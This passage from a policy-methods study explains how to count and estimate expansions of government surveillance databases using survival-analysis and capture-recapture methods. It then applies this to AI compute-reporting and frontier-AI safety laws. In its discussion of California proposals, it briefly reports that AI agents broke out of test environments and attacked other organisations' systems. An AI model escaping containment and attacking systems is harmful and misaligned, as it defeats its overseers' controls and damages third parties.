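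Stuessy also lists ten exemptions, which cover records such as investigatory files. Even under the broadest exemptions, for the Central Intelligence Agency and for criminal law enforcement, agencies must still publish a system's name, categories of records and routine uses in the *Federal Register*. But they can withhold other details, such as the sources of the records, and describe the rest in general terms. The Act covers only databases that officials search by a person's name or number.

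Vague wording biases the count of expansions downwards. If a notice from 1995 allows disclosure "to appropriate agencies for law enforcement purposes", the agency can begin sharing with ten more police forces without changing the notice. A careful agency that lists each recipient has to publish a new notice every time, so it would appear to expand its systems more often. Barnes and Bernstein say that routine uses should be narrowly tailored and that vague ones are more open to challenge in court, but a vague clause stands until someone challenges it. The codebook would label such a system "open-ended".

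Counting notices can also overstate expansion, because publishing a routine use only permits a disclosure, and the agency may never make one. The Act requires agencies to keep a log of outside disclosures, so a researcher could in principle check which new uses led to disclosures, but obtaining the logs for 200 systems would take a long time.

Notices sometimes appear after a system's use has already expanded. SAVE, a federal service that checks immigration status, began as a way to verify whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In May 2025 the government announced that states could use it to check voters in bulk by Social Security number. It published the revised notice at the end of October, so dating the expansion by the notice would place it about five months late.

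Nobody appears to have published a count of routine uses added across the federal government. This is surprising because, of the lists considered here, this one best combines size, dates and the inclusion of systems that no one has written about.

### Germany's inventory of surveillance powers

German researchers chose to list legal powers instead of databases. Their project goes back to a March 2010 Federal Constitutional Court ruling on a law that made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls. The court held that legislators must consider all existing data collections before adding another. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel built on this ruling to propose an "overall surveillance account", a running total of the state's surveillance powers.

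Poscher and Kilchling, whose scale of intrusiveness the section on definitions described, objected that lawyers discussed this total without asking how often officials used their powers. In their essay in Straub's collection, they say that everyone is working without clear information. Almost nobody in Germany will ever have the police secretly search their computer over the internet, yet that power gets far more attention from academics and politicians than the collection of passenger data, which affects everyone who takes a flight. They also report that official requests for information on bank accounts rose from an average of 290 a day in 2005 to 3,758 a day in 2018, about thirteen times as many.

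That rise came partly from new users. The system began as a tool against money laundering and terrorist financing, but tax and welfare offices gained access in 2005 and court bailiffs in 2013. The codebook would record an expansion in each of those years, and the number of requests would help a coder classify both expansions as major.

In January 2024 two federal ministries commissioned a full inventory from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, according to the institute's *Security Laws on the Test Bench* (2024). Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) reported that the resulting catalogue contained more than 3,200 statutory powers, most of them of medium severity. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer* (2026), a paper on the method, gives a figure of about 3,500 provisions and sub-provisions. An online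 version followed in May 2026, containing 5,256 powers as the law stood at the end of 2025, according to Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026).

None of those three numbers is a count of expansions. A graph of them would appear to show surveillance powers growing by more than 60% in a year, but the scores in the method paper describe the law of 2022, so the totals do not measure successive years. The totals may also differ in how finely the researchers split a provision into variants.

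The method paper also sets out how the scale of intrusiveness works. The researchers rate each power from 1 to 10 on nine features that make it severe, and then on nine safeguards, such as a judge's approval or a duty to delete the data. The features carry different weights, and the final intensity is

intensity = *S* − *S* × 0.15 × *M* / 10

where *S* is the severity score and *M* the safeguard score. The factor 0.15 means that safeguards can reduce a power's score by at most 15%. The researchers set this limit so that a secret computer search with strong safeguards would not end up with the same score as a simple database query with none.

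This makes the scale poor at detecting what Naarttijärvi calls safeguard rollbacks. A power with a severity of 6 and strong safeguards scoring 8 has an intensity of 5.28. If parliament weakens the safeguards until they score only 2, the intensity rises to 5.82, about half a point on a ten-point scale. A researcher looking for rollbacks should use the safeguard score directly. The paper's safeguard scores range from 1.3 to 8.1 across German law and often differ widely between powers of equal severity, so there is plenty of variation to study.

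The institute plans to update the platform every year. Once it has recorded the law at the end of 2026 in the same way as the law at the end of 2025, comparing the two will show which powers legislators added, widened or repealed in that year, whether or not newspapers reported the changes. That would be a real count of changes in the law, but it would miss cases where a police force stretches an old power, because the text stays the same. Germany's sixteen states also write their own police laws and copy from one another, so here too the cases are not independent. According to the method paper, rulings of the Constitutional Court also push the laws towards similar wording.

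Figures on how often officials use each power will take longer to collect. The Max Planck Society reported in 2025 that most authorities could not provide reliable numbers. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer* explains that some officials compile annual totals by leafing through paper files, and that police forces have deliberately switched off the counting functions in their case software, partly so that managers can't use them to monitor staff. Statutes that require statistics usually do so because the power caused public controversy when parliament debated it. Official figures therefore cover controversial powers best, and figures on the less controversial ones, which are most needed for a base rate, are the hardest to find.

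### Sampling people instead of scandals

Another approach is to start with the people in a database and trace what has happened to their data. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, compared the criminal records that public bodies and private companies held on 104 New Jersey residents, and interviewed people about the results. Courts and police create these records to process cases. Private firms then turn them into background checks and risk scores for employers and landlords, which Lageson regards as function creep. She found that people faced wrong data, misleading data and data they had no way of finding out about. Many gave up trying to correct the data.

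Unlike studies that begin with a notorious error, this design includes ordinary people whose records never reached the news, so it avoids one kind of selection and can measure how common errors are. In an earlier article on a New Jersey sample of about the same size, Lageson and Robert Stewart found that commercial checks wrongly attributed an offence to at least half of the participants and missed a real one for about nine in ten.

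However, the 104 people count as one case as evidence of how often databases expand. They all live in one state, and their records passed through the same few systems, which Lageson chose to study because of their secondary use. Adding a thousand participants would improve the estimate of how many people the practice harms, but not the estimate of how many databases are put to a second use. The 104 people are also not a random sample of everyone with a criminal record, unless the researcher chose them at random from a full list.

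An earlier study by the same researcher comes closer to what a count needs. In *Digitizing and Disclosing Personal Data*, Lageson, Webster and Sandoval examined a fixed list of 200 government websites that publish criminal records, covering police, courts, prisons and central record offices in every state. They looked at what each site released, which often included full names, dates of birth and home addresses. They did not set out to date when each office first put its records online, or to compare online publication with the purpose in the office's founding law. A researcher could reuse the list and might find many of the dates in archived copies of the websites.

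## From a count of expansions to a rate

Suppose a researcher obtains a complete list of 40 registers and traces each one from its founding. Twelve expanded, 20 closed without expanding, and eight are still running with their original purpose. The share that expanded is 30%, but that figure depends heavily on how old the registers are.

Imagine two countries whose registers expand at the same rate, 2.4% a year, and never close. One country set up all its registers two years ago and the other 25 years ago. On average, 5% of the first country's registers will have expanded by now and 45% of the second's. A critic could cite the second country and a defender the first, even though the two governments behave the same way.

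### Expansions per system-year

The remedy is the one behind Lewis's figure of 3.8% a year for agency deaths, which is to divide by time instead of by the number of systems. A system-year is one system in operation for one year. The researcher counts each register's years until it first expands, closes or reaches the end of the study. These are the invented figures for the 40 registers:

| What happened | Registers | System-years before it happened |
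|---|---|---|
| Expanded | 12 | 120 |
| Closed without expanding | 20 | 200 |
| Still running, not expanded | 8 | 180 |
| **Total** | **40** | **500** |

The rate is then

λ = first expansions / system-years = 12 / 500 = 2.4% a year

This estimates the hazard rate, the chance per year that a system that has not yet expanded will do so. The 500 excludes the years after a register's first expansion, because that register can no longer have a first expansion. Second and third expansions need a separate count.

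Multiplying 2.4% by ten gives 24%, which is slightly too high as a ten-year figure, because registers that expand early are no longer there to expand later. If the rate is constant, the chance of a first expansion within *t* years is

1 − exp(−λ*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.024 × 10) ≈ 21%

where exp is the exponential function. This is the continuous version of saying that 97.6% of registers stay narrow each year and multiplying that by itself ten times.

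### Systems that close first

The 21% assumes that every register stays open for ten years, but in the example 20 of them closed, which is 20 / 500 = 4% a year. Closure is a competing event, meaning that a closed register can't expand. Medical statisticians have the same problem with drug side effects, since a patient who dies can't go on to develop one. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities*, give the formula for two constant rates. With λ for expansion and μ for closure, it is

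λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)*t*)) = 0.024 / 0.064 × (1 − exp(−0.64)) ≈ 18%

The second factor is the chance that either event happens within ten years, and the first is the share of those events that are expansions. The gap between the two formulas grows with time:

| Years after founding | Ignoring closure | With closure at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 21% | 18% |
| 20 | 38% | 27% |
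| 30 | 51% | 32% |

With closure included, the chance never goes above 37.5%, however long the period, because most registers close before they would have expanded.

When competing events are common, ignoring them can greatly overestimate the risk. Stegherr and colleagues use a leukaemia trial in which 96 patients took a drug. Thirty-five developed a severe shortage of blood platelets, while 56 died or finished treatment without one. Follow-up averaged 137 days and the longest was 802. With those figures, the formula that ignores competing events gives a risk of about 88% by day 802. The formula that includes them gives 38%, close to the 36.5% of patients who had the shortage.

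Both columns of the table are useful. As *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains, people have interpreted the figure that ignores competing events as the probability in an ideal world where those events don't exist. A critic may want that figure if the new law would be very hard to repeal. For an ordinary register, the lower figure is the better forecast. Neither formula accounts for a legislature closing a register because it expects an expansion, which would mean the closed registers were riskier than those that stayed open.

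Closures can be hard to date, because a law may lapse while the system it authorised keeps running. Title VII of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target, expired on 12 June 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in early December Congress was still weighing renewal and collection was continuing under a one-year court approval from March. A coder should therefore keep counting system-years and record a closure only if collection stops.

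### Systems whose fate is still unknown

The eight registers still running with their original purpose are censored cases, because the study ended before anyone could see whether they would expand. The true share that ever expands is therefore between 30% (12 of 40, if none of the eight does) and 50% (20 of 40, if all of them do).

Censored cases have no outcome, but dropping them would discard 180 years in which registers could have expanded and didn't, raising the rate to 12 / 320, or 3.8% a year. Counting them as registers that never expand is also wrong, since the youngest may have been open for only a year. The system-year method counts how long each one has lasted so far without expanding.

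Leaving out closed registers can bias the yearly rate in either direction, as it can the share that expanded. If the list includes only open registers and all 12 that expanded are still open, the rate becomes 12 expansions in 300 system-years, or 4% a year. If nine of those 12 have since closed, the list has only three expansions in 210 system-years, and the rate falls to 1.4%.

Drug trials give some idea of how much these choices matter. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises a comparison of methods on 186 kinds of side effect in 17 trials. The simple share of patients affected was off by less than 5% on average, but at worst it understated the risk by a factor of three. A standard method that allows for censoring but ignores competing events overstated the risk by a factor of 1.2 on average and five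 at worst. The simple share may have done well because many patients died or left treatment before the trial ended, so few cases were censored. A list of recent surveillance systems would have many censored cases, so the simple share would probably do worse.

### How uncertain the 2.4% is

Twelve expansions is a small enough number that another 40 registers with the same true rate might have had eight or 17 by chance alone. A quick estimate of the rate's standard error is the square root of the number of events, divided by the system-years, or √12 / 500 ≈ 0.7%. Going about two standard errors either way gives a range of 1.0% to 3.8% a year.

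A method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady rate, is more exact for small counts. It gives a range of 1.2% to 4.2% a year. A true rate of 1.2% would produce 12 or more expansions in 500 system-years only about one time in 40, and a rate of 4.2% would produce 12 or fewer about as rarely. With closure at 4% a year, the ten-year chance of expansion is then between 10% and 29%.

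The closure rate is uncertain too, but that uncertainty matters less. The rate's interval runs from 2.4% to 6.2% a year, and over that range the ten-year figure falls only from 19% to 16%.

### When nothing has expanded yet

A count of zero is common for a new kind of register, and its defenders may present it as reassuring. Suppose ten registers have each run for three years and none has expanded. If the true rate is *r* a year, the chance of seeing no expansions in those 30 system-years is exp(−30*r*). That chance is 5% when 30*r* is about 3, so the record would be unlikely only if the rate were above about 10% a year. At that rate, 63% of registers would expand within ten years if none closed.

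This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After no events in *n* observations, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3/*n*. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels, and at 80% the 3 becomes 1.6.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the event, and for how long. Thoroughness matters a lot with surveillance. If only half of all expansions become known, the upper limit for the ten registers doubles to 20% a year. After 500 system-years with no known expansions, the limit would be 1.2% a year instead of 0.6%.

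An upper limit doesn't say what the rate probably is. For that, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of induction after Bayes's own. If an event occurred in *s* of *n* past trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next one at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

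If each system-year counts as a trial, each of the ten registers has a 1/32, or about 3%, chance of expanding per year. The rule assumes that, before any data, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It therefore gives a register that nobody has observed a 50% chance of expanding in its first year, which hardly anyone would believe.

The answer also depends on how finely the forecaster divides time. Take a single register that has run for one year without expanding. Counting in years, its chance of expanding in the next year is 1/3. Counting in months, the rule puts the chance over the next twelve months at 48%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a version that avoids this. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

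1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^−*S*

with *S* set to 1 if there have been none. For the ten registers this gives a ten-year chance of 25% for any one of them. For the 12 expansions in 500 system-years it gives 21%, the same as the simple formula, because with that much data the starting assumption hardly matters. With 30 system-years and no expansions, the 25% comes mostly from the assumption.

All versions of Laplace's rule also imply that any register will eventually expand if it stays open, however long it has stayed narrow. The biologist Haldane proposed an alternative that leaves some probability that the event never happens. That seems more sensible for a register of boats or cattle, which the police may never want to use.

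### Estimating the expansions that nobody found

The calculations so far treat the 12 known expansions as the total. The overlap between two sources, such as press archives and auditors' files, can be used to estimate how many expansions nobody found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging one catch and checking what share of the next catch is tagged.

Suppose that press archives for a whole country record 30 expansions, auditors' files record 20, and 12 appear in both. The press found 12 of the auditors' 20, so it seems to find 60% of expansions. If its 30 are 60% of the total, the total is

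30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two sources together name 38 different expansions, so 12 are missing from both.

This works only if appearing in one source makes an expansion no more likely to appear in the other. In practice the same conspicuous cases tend to be in both. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) makes this point about killings by police. Victims are more likely to be listed if they were well known, or if they died in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Expansions might differ in the same way. Suppose there are 80, of which 20 are prominent and 60 obscure. If the press finds 90% of the prominent ones and 20% of the others, and the auditors find 55% and 15%, then the press has 30, the auditors have 20, and about 12 are in both. The formula still gives 50, although the true number is 80.

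The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two databases in this way to estimate that police committed about 7,427 homicides from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011. In *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) objected that the two databases were unlikely to be independent. HRDAG usually works with three or more lists, and had typically found that a death on one list was more likely to be on another. In a follow-up, *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum used lists of killings from several other countries to estimate a plausible range for this dependence, then recalculated the total across that range.

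Anyone counting expansions can do the same. Let θ be the factor by which being in one source multiplies the odds of being in the other. The number missing from both is then

θ × (only in press × only in audits) / in both = θ × (18 × 8) / 12 = 12θ

If θ is 1, the sources are independent and the total is 50. If θ is 2, the total is 62, and if it is 3.5, the total is 80. θ can also be less than 1, for example if journalists skip cases that auditors have already published, and then 50 is too high.

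The result puts *d*₁, the chance that an expansion becomes known, at an estimated 38 out of 50 (76%) under independence and 38 out of 80 (48%) with θ at 3.5. If the same shares apply to the 40 registers, they had about 16 or 25 expansions in total, including the 12 known ones. The rate rises to at least 3.2% or 5.1% a year, and the ten-year chance to at least 23% or 33%. These are minimums because a register that expanded in secret stopped being narrow earlier than the researcher thinks, so the true number of system-years is below 500.

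The method gives no information about narrow systems that nobody has written about, however good the two sources are. Both sources record only expansions, so neither has an entry for a register that never expanded. The method can therefore correct the number of expansions among the systems on a complete list, but the list has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether the rate stays constant

The formulas treat a register's chance of expanding as the same every year, which is probably false. The American phone records programme began within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and four of the EU's six databases first expanded through the same two regulations.

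To check for this, the researcher can split the system-years into periods and calculate a rate for each. Suppose 100 of the 500 system-years fall within two years after a terrorist attack, and eight of the 12 expansions happened in them. The rate is then 8% a year in the two years after an attack and 1% a year otherwise. If the rate were constant, the chance of eight or more expansions falling in those 100 system-years would be less than one in a thousand. This calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the two-year window before looking at the dates of the expansions.

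The ten-year forecast now depends on how many attacks happen. It is still 18% with one attack, because two years in ten is the same proportion as in the data. It is about 8% with none and about 26% with two. We can't predict the number of attacks from the history of registers.

Clustering also makes the 12 expansions weaker evidence. If they came from about five separate decisions, such as an emergency law that widened four registers at once, the interval around 2.4% should be closer to the one for five events. It would widen from 1.2–4.2% to very roughly 0.8–5.6% a year, and the ten-year chance would be between 6% and 36%.

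Differences between systems can make registers seem to become safer with age even when no register's own rate has changed. Imagine 100 registers, half of which interest the police and expand at 10% a year, while the other half hold dull records and expand at 0.5%. At the start the average rate is about 5%. After ten years most of the interesting ones have expanded and left the count, so the average among the rest is about 3%, and after twenty years it is below 2%. Calculating separate rates for the two kinds avoids this problem, but with only 12 expansions, one group may have just two or three, and its interval will be very wide.

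In simulations, Stegherr and colleagues found that ignoring competing events distorted estimates more than wrongly assuming constant rates did. In their leukaemia trial, the rates clearly changed over time, yet the constant-rate formula with competing events gave almost the same answer as the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which does not require constant rates. That estimator works through the events in order and, at each expansion, adds to a running total the share of systems that were still open and narrow just before, multiplied by the fraction of those systems that expanded.

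This helps when describing a list of old systems, where the average rate over the period studied is mostly what matters. It helps less with forecasting. A trial estimates risk over the same months in which doctors watched the patients, but a forecast for a new law covers future years, which may have a different mix of crises and quiet periods than the years studied.

### Reporting a range

When the data can't settle which assumptions are right, it is better to show how the answer changes with each of them than to pick one. For the 40 registers it looks like this:

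| Assumption | Chance of a first expansion within ten years |
|---|---|
| Constant rates, every expansion known | 18% |
| Same, allowing for chance in 12 independent events | 10% to 29% |
| Same, but the 12 came from about five decisions | 6% to 36% |
| Between zero and two crises in the ten years | 8% to 26% |
| Some expansions hidden (48% to 76% known) | 23% to 33%, or more |

The rows overlap, so adding their widths would count some of the uncertainty twice. One reasonable way to get a single range is to take the widest row, which allows for clustering, and correct its upper end for hidden expansions, assuming the press and auditors are independent. This raises the upper end from 36% to about 44%. A researcher could then report "about 20%, plausibly anywhere from 6% to 44%" alongside the table, so that readers who reject an assumption can see how much it matters.

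Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many expansions, or roughly 48 in 2,000 system-years. That would require a great deal of coding and still not account for hidden expansions. Spending a few weeks in auditors' files would be more useful for finding those.

For some decisions, a better use of time than either is to check how many of the known expansions did damage. With the earlier break-even probability of 25%, the legislator can't decide from a range of 6% to 44%. But that threshold applied only to damaging expansions. If half of first expansions do real damage, the range for those is roughly 3% to 22%, which is entirely below 25%, so the law would be worth passing. Reading the 12 known cases closely enough to judge the damage might therefore settle more than another thousand system-years would, although later expansions of the same registers would raise the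 range again.

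## What has happened to compute reporting so far

Since October 2023 governments have written a series of AI laws that refer to compute, but most of them don't require developers to report how much they used. They use compute only to decide which developers must do other things, such as publish a safety plan or report an accident. A coder should keep these laws separate from compute reporting laws, because they collect different data and would expand in different ways. A government could expand compute reporting by passing a list of training runs to its intelligence agencies, and accident reporting by broadening the definition of an accident.

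### Duties to report training runs

The first compute reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It directed the US Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, their safety test results, and who held and protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, had to report its location and total computing power. These thresholds were provisional, and Commerce was to update them as needed.

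The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Patel cites. Commerce already used that act to survey industries that matter to national defence, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have added AI developers to the surveys, with reports every quarter. So the first compute reporting scheme was a new use of an older power. A coder who treats Commerce's industrial surveys as the system would count the order as an expansion, because it added a group of companies and a kind of data, while a coder who starts from the order would count a new system with no expansions. This is probably the best evidence for the critics in the record of compute reporting, but it depends on that choice of starting point.

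The proposed rule was slightly narrower than the order, covering only clusters with networks above 300 gigabits a second instead of 100. It never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, though they can argue that the model is not dangerous. Developers must also keep technical documents that state the training compute and hand them over on request.

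The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. An expansion of the EU's reporting duty would therefore be public and dated, but might never come to a vote. The codebook would record the authority as "new law" and note that no parliament had approved it. The Commission had not changed the threshold by mid-2026, when CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of AI rules, still listed it as 10^25.

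### Laws that use compute to decide who is covered

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists what a developer must publish with each new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The list does not include a compute figure. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger.

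The state therefore has no figures with which to check who is covered. The calculation is complicated even for developers, because SB 53 adds up the compute for the original training run and any later modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error) and 2 × 10^25 on an update. No single stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated model is covered. An outsider would find this total very hard to work out. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to prefer ones that people other than the developer can verify.

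The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must consider trade secrets and security first, but the sharing clause doesn't limit what recipients do with the reports. If a federal agency began receiving every report, the coder would not record an expansion, because the law allowed it from the start. The vague notices under the Privacy Act create the same problem.

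SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists concessions to the bill's opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill also lost a clause that let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented as one of the law's strengths when he signed it. Changing who is covered still requires a new law, so a quiet expansion is harder in California than in the EU.

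New York's RAISE Act is hard to code because the governor signed one text after she and lawmakers had agreed to change it. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the text she signed in December 2025. It covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and cheaper models "distilled" from them, meaning small models trained on the output of large ones. According to CSIS, the final version dropped distilled models and adopted California's revenue test. But it also added the risk of losing control of a model and lowered the death threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 to 50. A coder who used the December text as the baseline would therefore record both an expansion and a narrowing before the law took effect. The final text is the better baseline because changes had been agreed before the signing.

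Under the RAISE Act, large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened in November 2026. The Paypers reports that a new office called DIGIT will oversee them, and that they must report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026 and is the first state to require yearly independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, most duties start on 1 January 2028, but a few, such as a yearly statement of who owns the company, start in 2027.

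The table applies the codebook to the five regimes.

| Law | Trigger | Data reported | Recipient | Permitted uses | Changes since enactment | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data); clusters of 10^20 a second | Training plans, test results, security of weights; location and size of clusters | Commerce Department | Broad: national defence and "safe, reliable, and effective AI" | None; draft rule would have narrowed it | Revoked January 2025 |
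| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Notice that a model has crossed the line; training compute on request | European Commission | Deciding which models carry heavier duties, and supervising them | None to the threshold by mid-2026 | Duty in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Review of incidents; sharing with other state bodies and the federal government | None | In force since January 2026 |
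| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Registration; safety incidents | DIGIT | Oversight of developers' safety plans | Rewritten before it began | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Ownership; safety incidents; full audit reports | State emergency agency and attorney general | Review and enforcement | None | First duties January 2027, most January 2028 |

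Only the first two rows are compute reporting in the strict sense, and only the EU's is still running.

### Proposals

The codebook records changes to a system, so a bill to widen one does not count until it passes. Proposals still help forecasters because they show which changes people are pushing for.

In California they are pushing hard. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more of the detail. If the legislature adopted all of them, a coder would have to take them one at a time:

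- Developers would disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This adds a kind of data, so it is an expansion. It would also be California's first duty to report compute, and would move SB 53 from one group of laws to the other.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident. This is an expansion too, and would share an event number with the first if one law made both changes.
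- The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. This is a heavier burden but adds no purpose, user, group or kind of data.
- State officials could order an emergency shutdown of a model if its developer refused to contain it. This is the hard one. Under the codebook, a change is major if it lets officials act against someone on a ground outside the stated purpose. But SB 53 already says that incident reports help the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". One coder might say that a shutdown is a response, and another that a transparency law has become a licence to switch things off.

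Much of this is old, since shutdown and outside audits were part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, concluded that the shutdown idea had lost traction. Reports then emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and by November the idea was back. This fits the earlier point that expansions cluster around crises. A critic could add that a modest law passed first and the rejected parts followed. A defender could answer that lawmakers were responding to real attacks, and that SB 53 may have missed the events that alarmed people because it only covers incidents involving deaths, injuries or a demonstrably higher risk of catastrophe.

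Supporters of these laws also expect them to grow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Neither report predicts that a register will be used for something sinister. But if even supporters expect the laws to grow, a forecaster should put the chance of some expansion fairly high and estimate the chance of a damaging one separately.

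California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check on customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. This is close to what worries Lu, because it would have made cloud companies act as inspectors. None of the three state laws that passed puts duties on cloud companies.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, which alone could ask a federal judge to halt a model. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one, which is a safeguard against new users of the system. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and this would be a competing event for SB 53. If the same reports then went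 to the Commerce Department, a coder would have to decide whether the state system had closed or moved, as with the imaginary fishing register.

A federal executive order of June 2026 allows companies to voluntarily give officials access to their models before release. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the order gives no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. The count excludes this scheme because companies have no legal duty to take part.

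Voluntary schemes can lead to compulsory ones, and proposed laws on data centres have moved from one to the other. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares a 2024 Senate bill that would have set up voluntary reporting of AI's environmental impact with a 2026 House bill that would require yearly public reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. The voluntary system was never set up, so it can't have expanded, and the House bill has not passed either.

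The 2026 bill covers sites based on their electrical power and collects environmental data, so it isn't compute reporting, but it could easily become useful for that. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 50 megawatts runs about 33,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would perform 3.3 × 10^26 operations in 116 days, and even at a third of that speed they would pass 10^26. An environmental register of such sites would therefore also list places where someone could train a model above the state thresholds. A forecaster should probably watch this register more closely than a list of training runs, since its stated purpose has nothing to do with AI safety.

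Chip tracking is another system closely related to compute reporting. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required American AI chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell the Commerce Department if chips had been diverted. This would produce data about hardware and its owners but not about training runs. A coder would treat it as a separate system unless a later law joined the two.

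### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations. In a post on X, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

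The argument for a lower threshold is that 10^26 misses too many models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has reportedly said that most of the 2026 Claude models used less compute than that. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. If these estimates are right, a law meant for the most advanced AI was covering only a few ageing models. But developers seldom publish the figures, and McCandlish's claim is hard to check from outside because the state laws with the 10^26 threshold don't require anyone to report compute.

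The state laws may still apply to Anthropic even if the claim is true. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the compute threshold, and the word "most" in the claim allows for one such model. The Paypers lists Anthropic among the firms that must register in New York.

Sacks's argument depends mostly on the word "eventually". In the earlier example, where the cost of compute halves every two years, a run at the threshold falls from $40 million to $1.25 million after ten years, which many start-ups could afford. A fixed compute threshold will therefore eventually cover small firms wherever legislators set it, and a threshold ten times lower will do so about six and a half years sooner.

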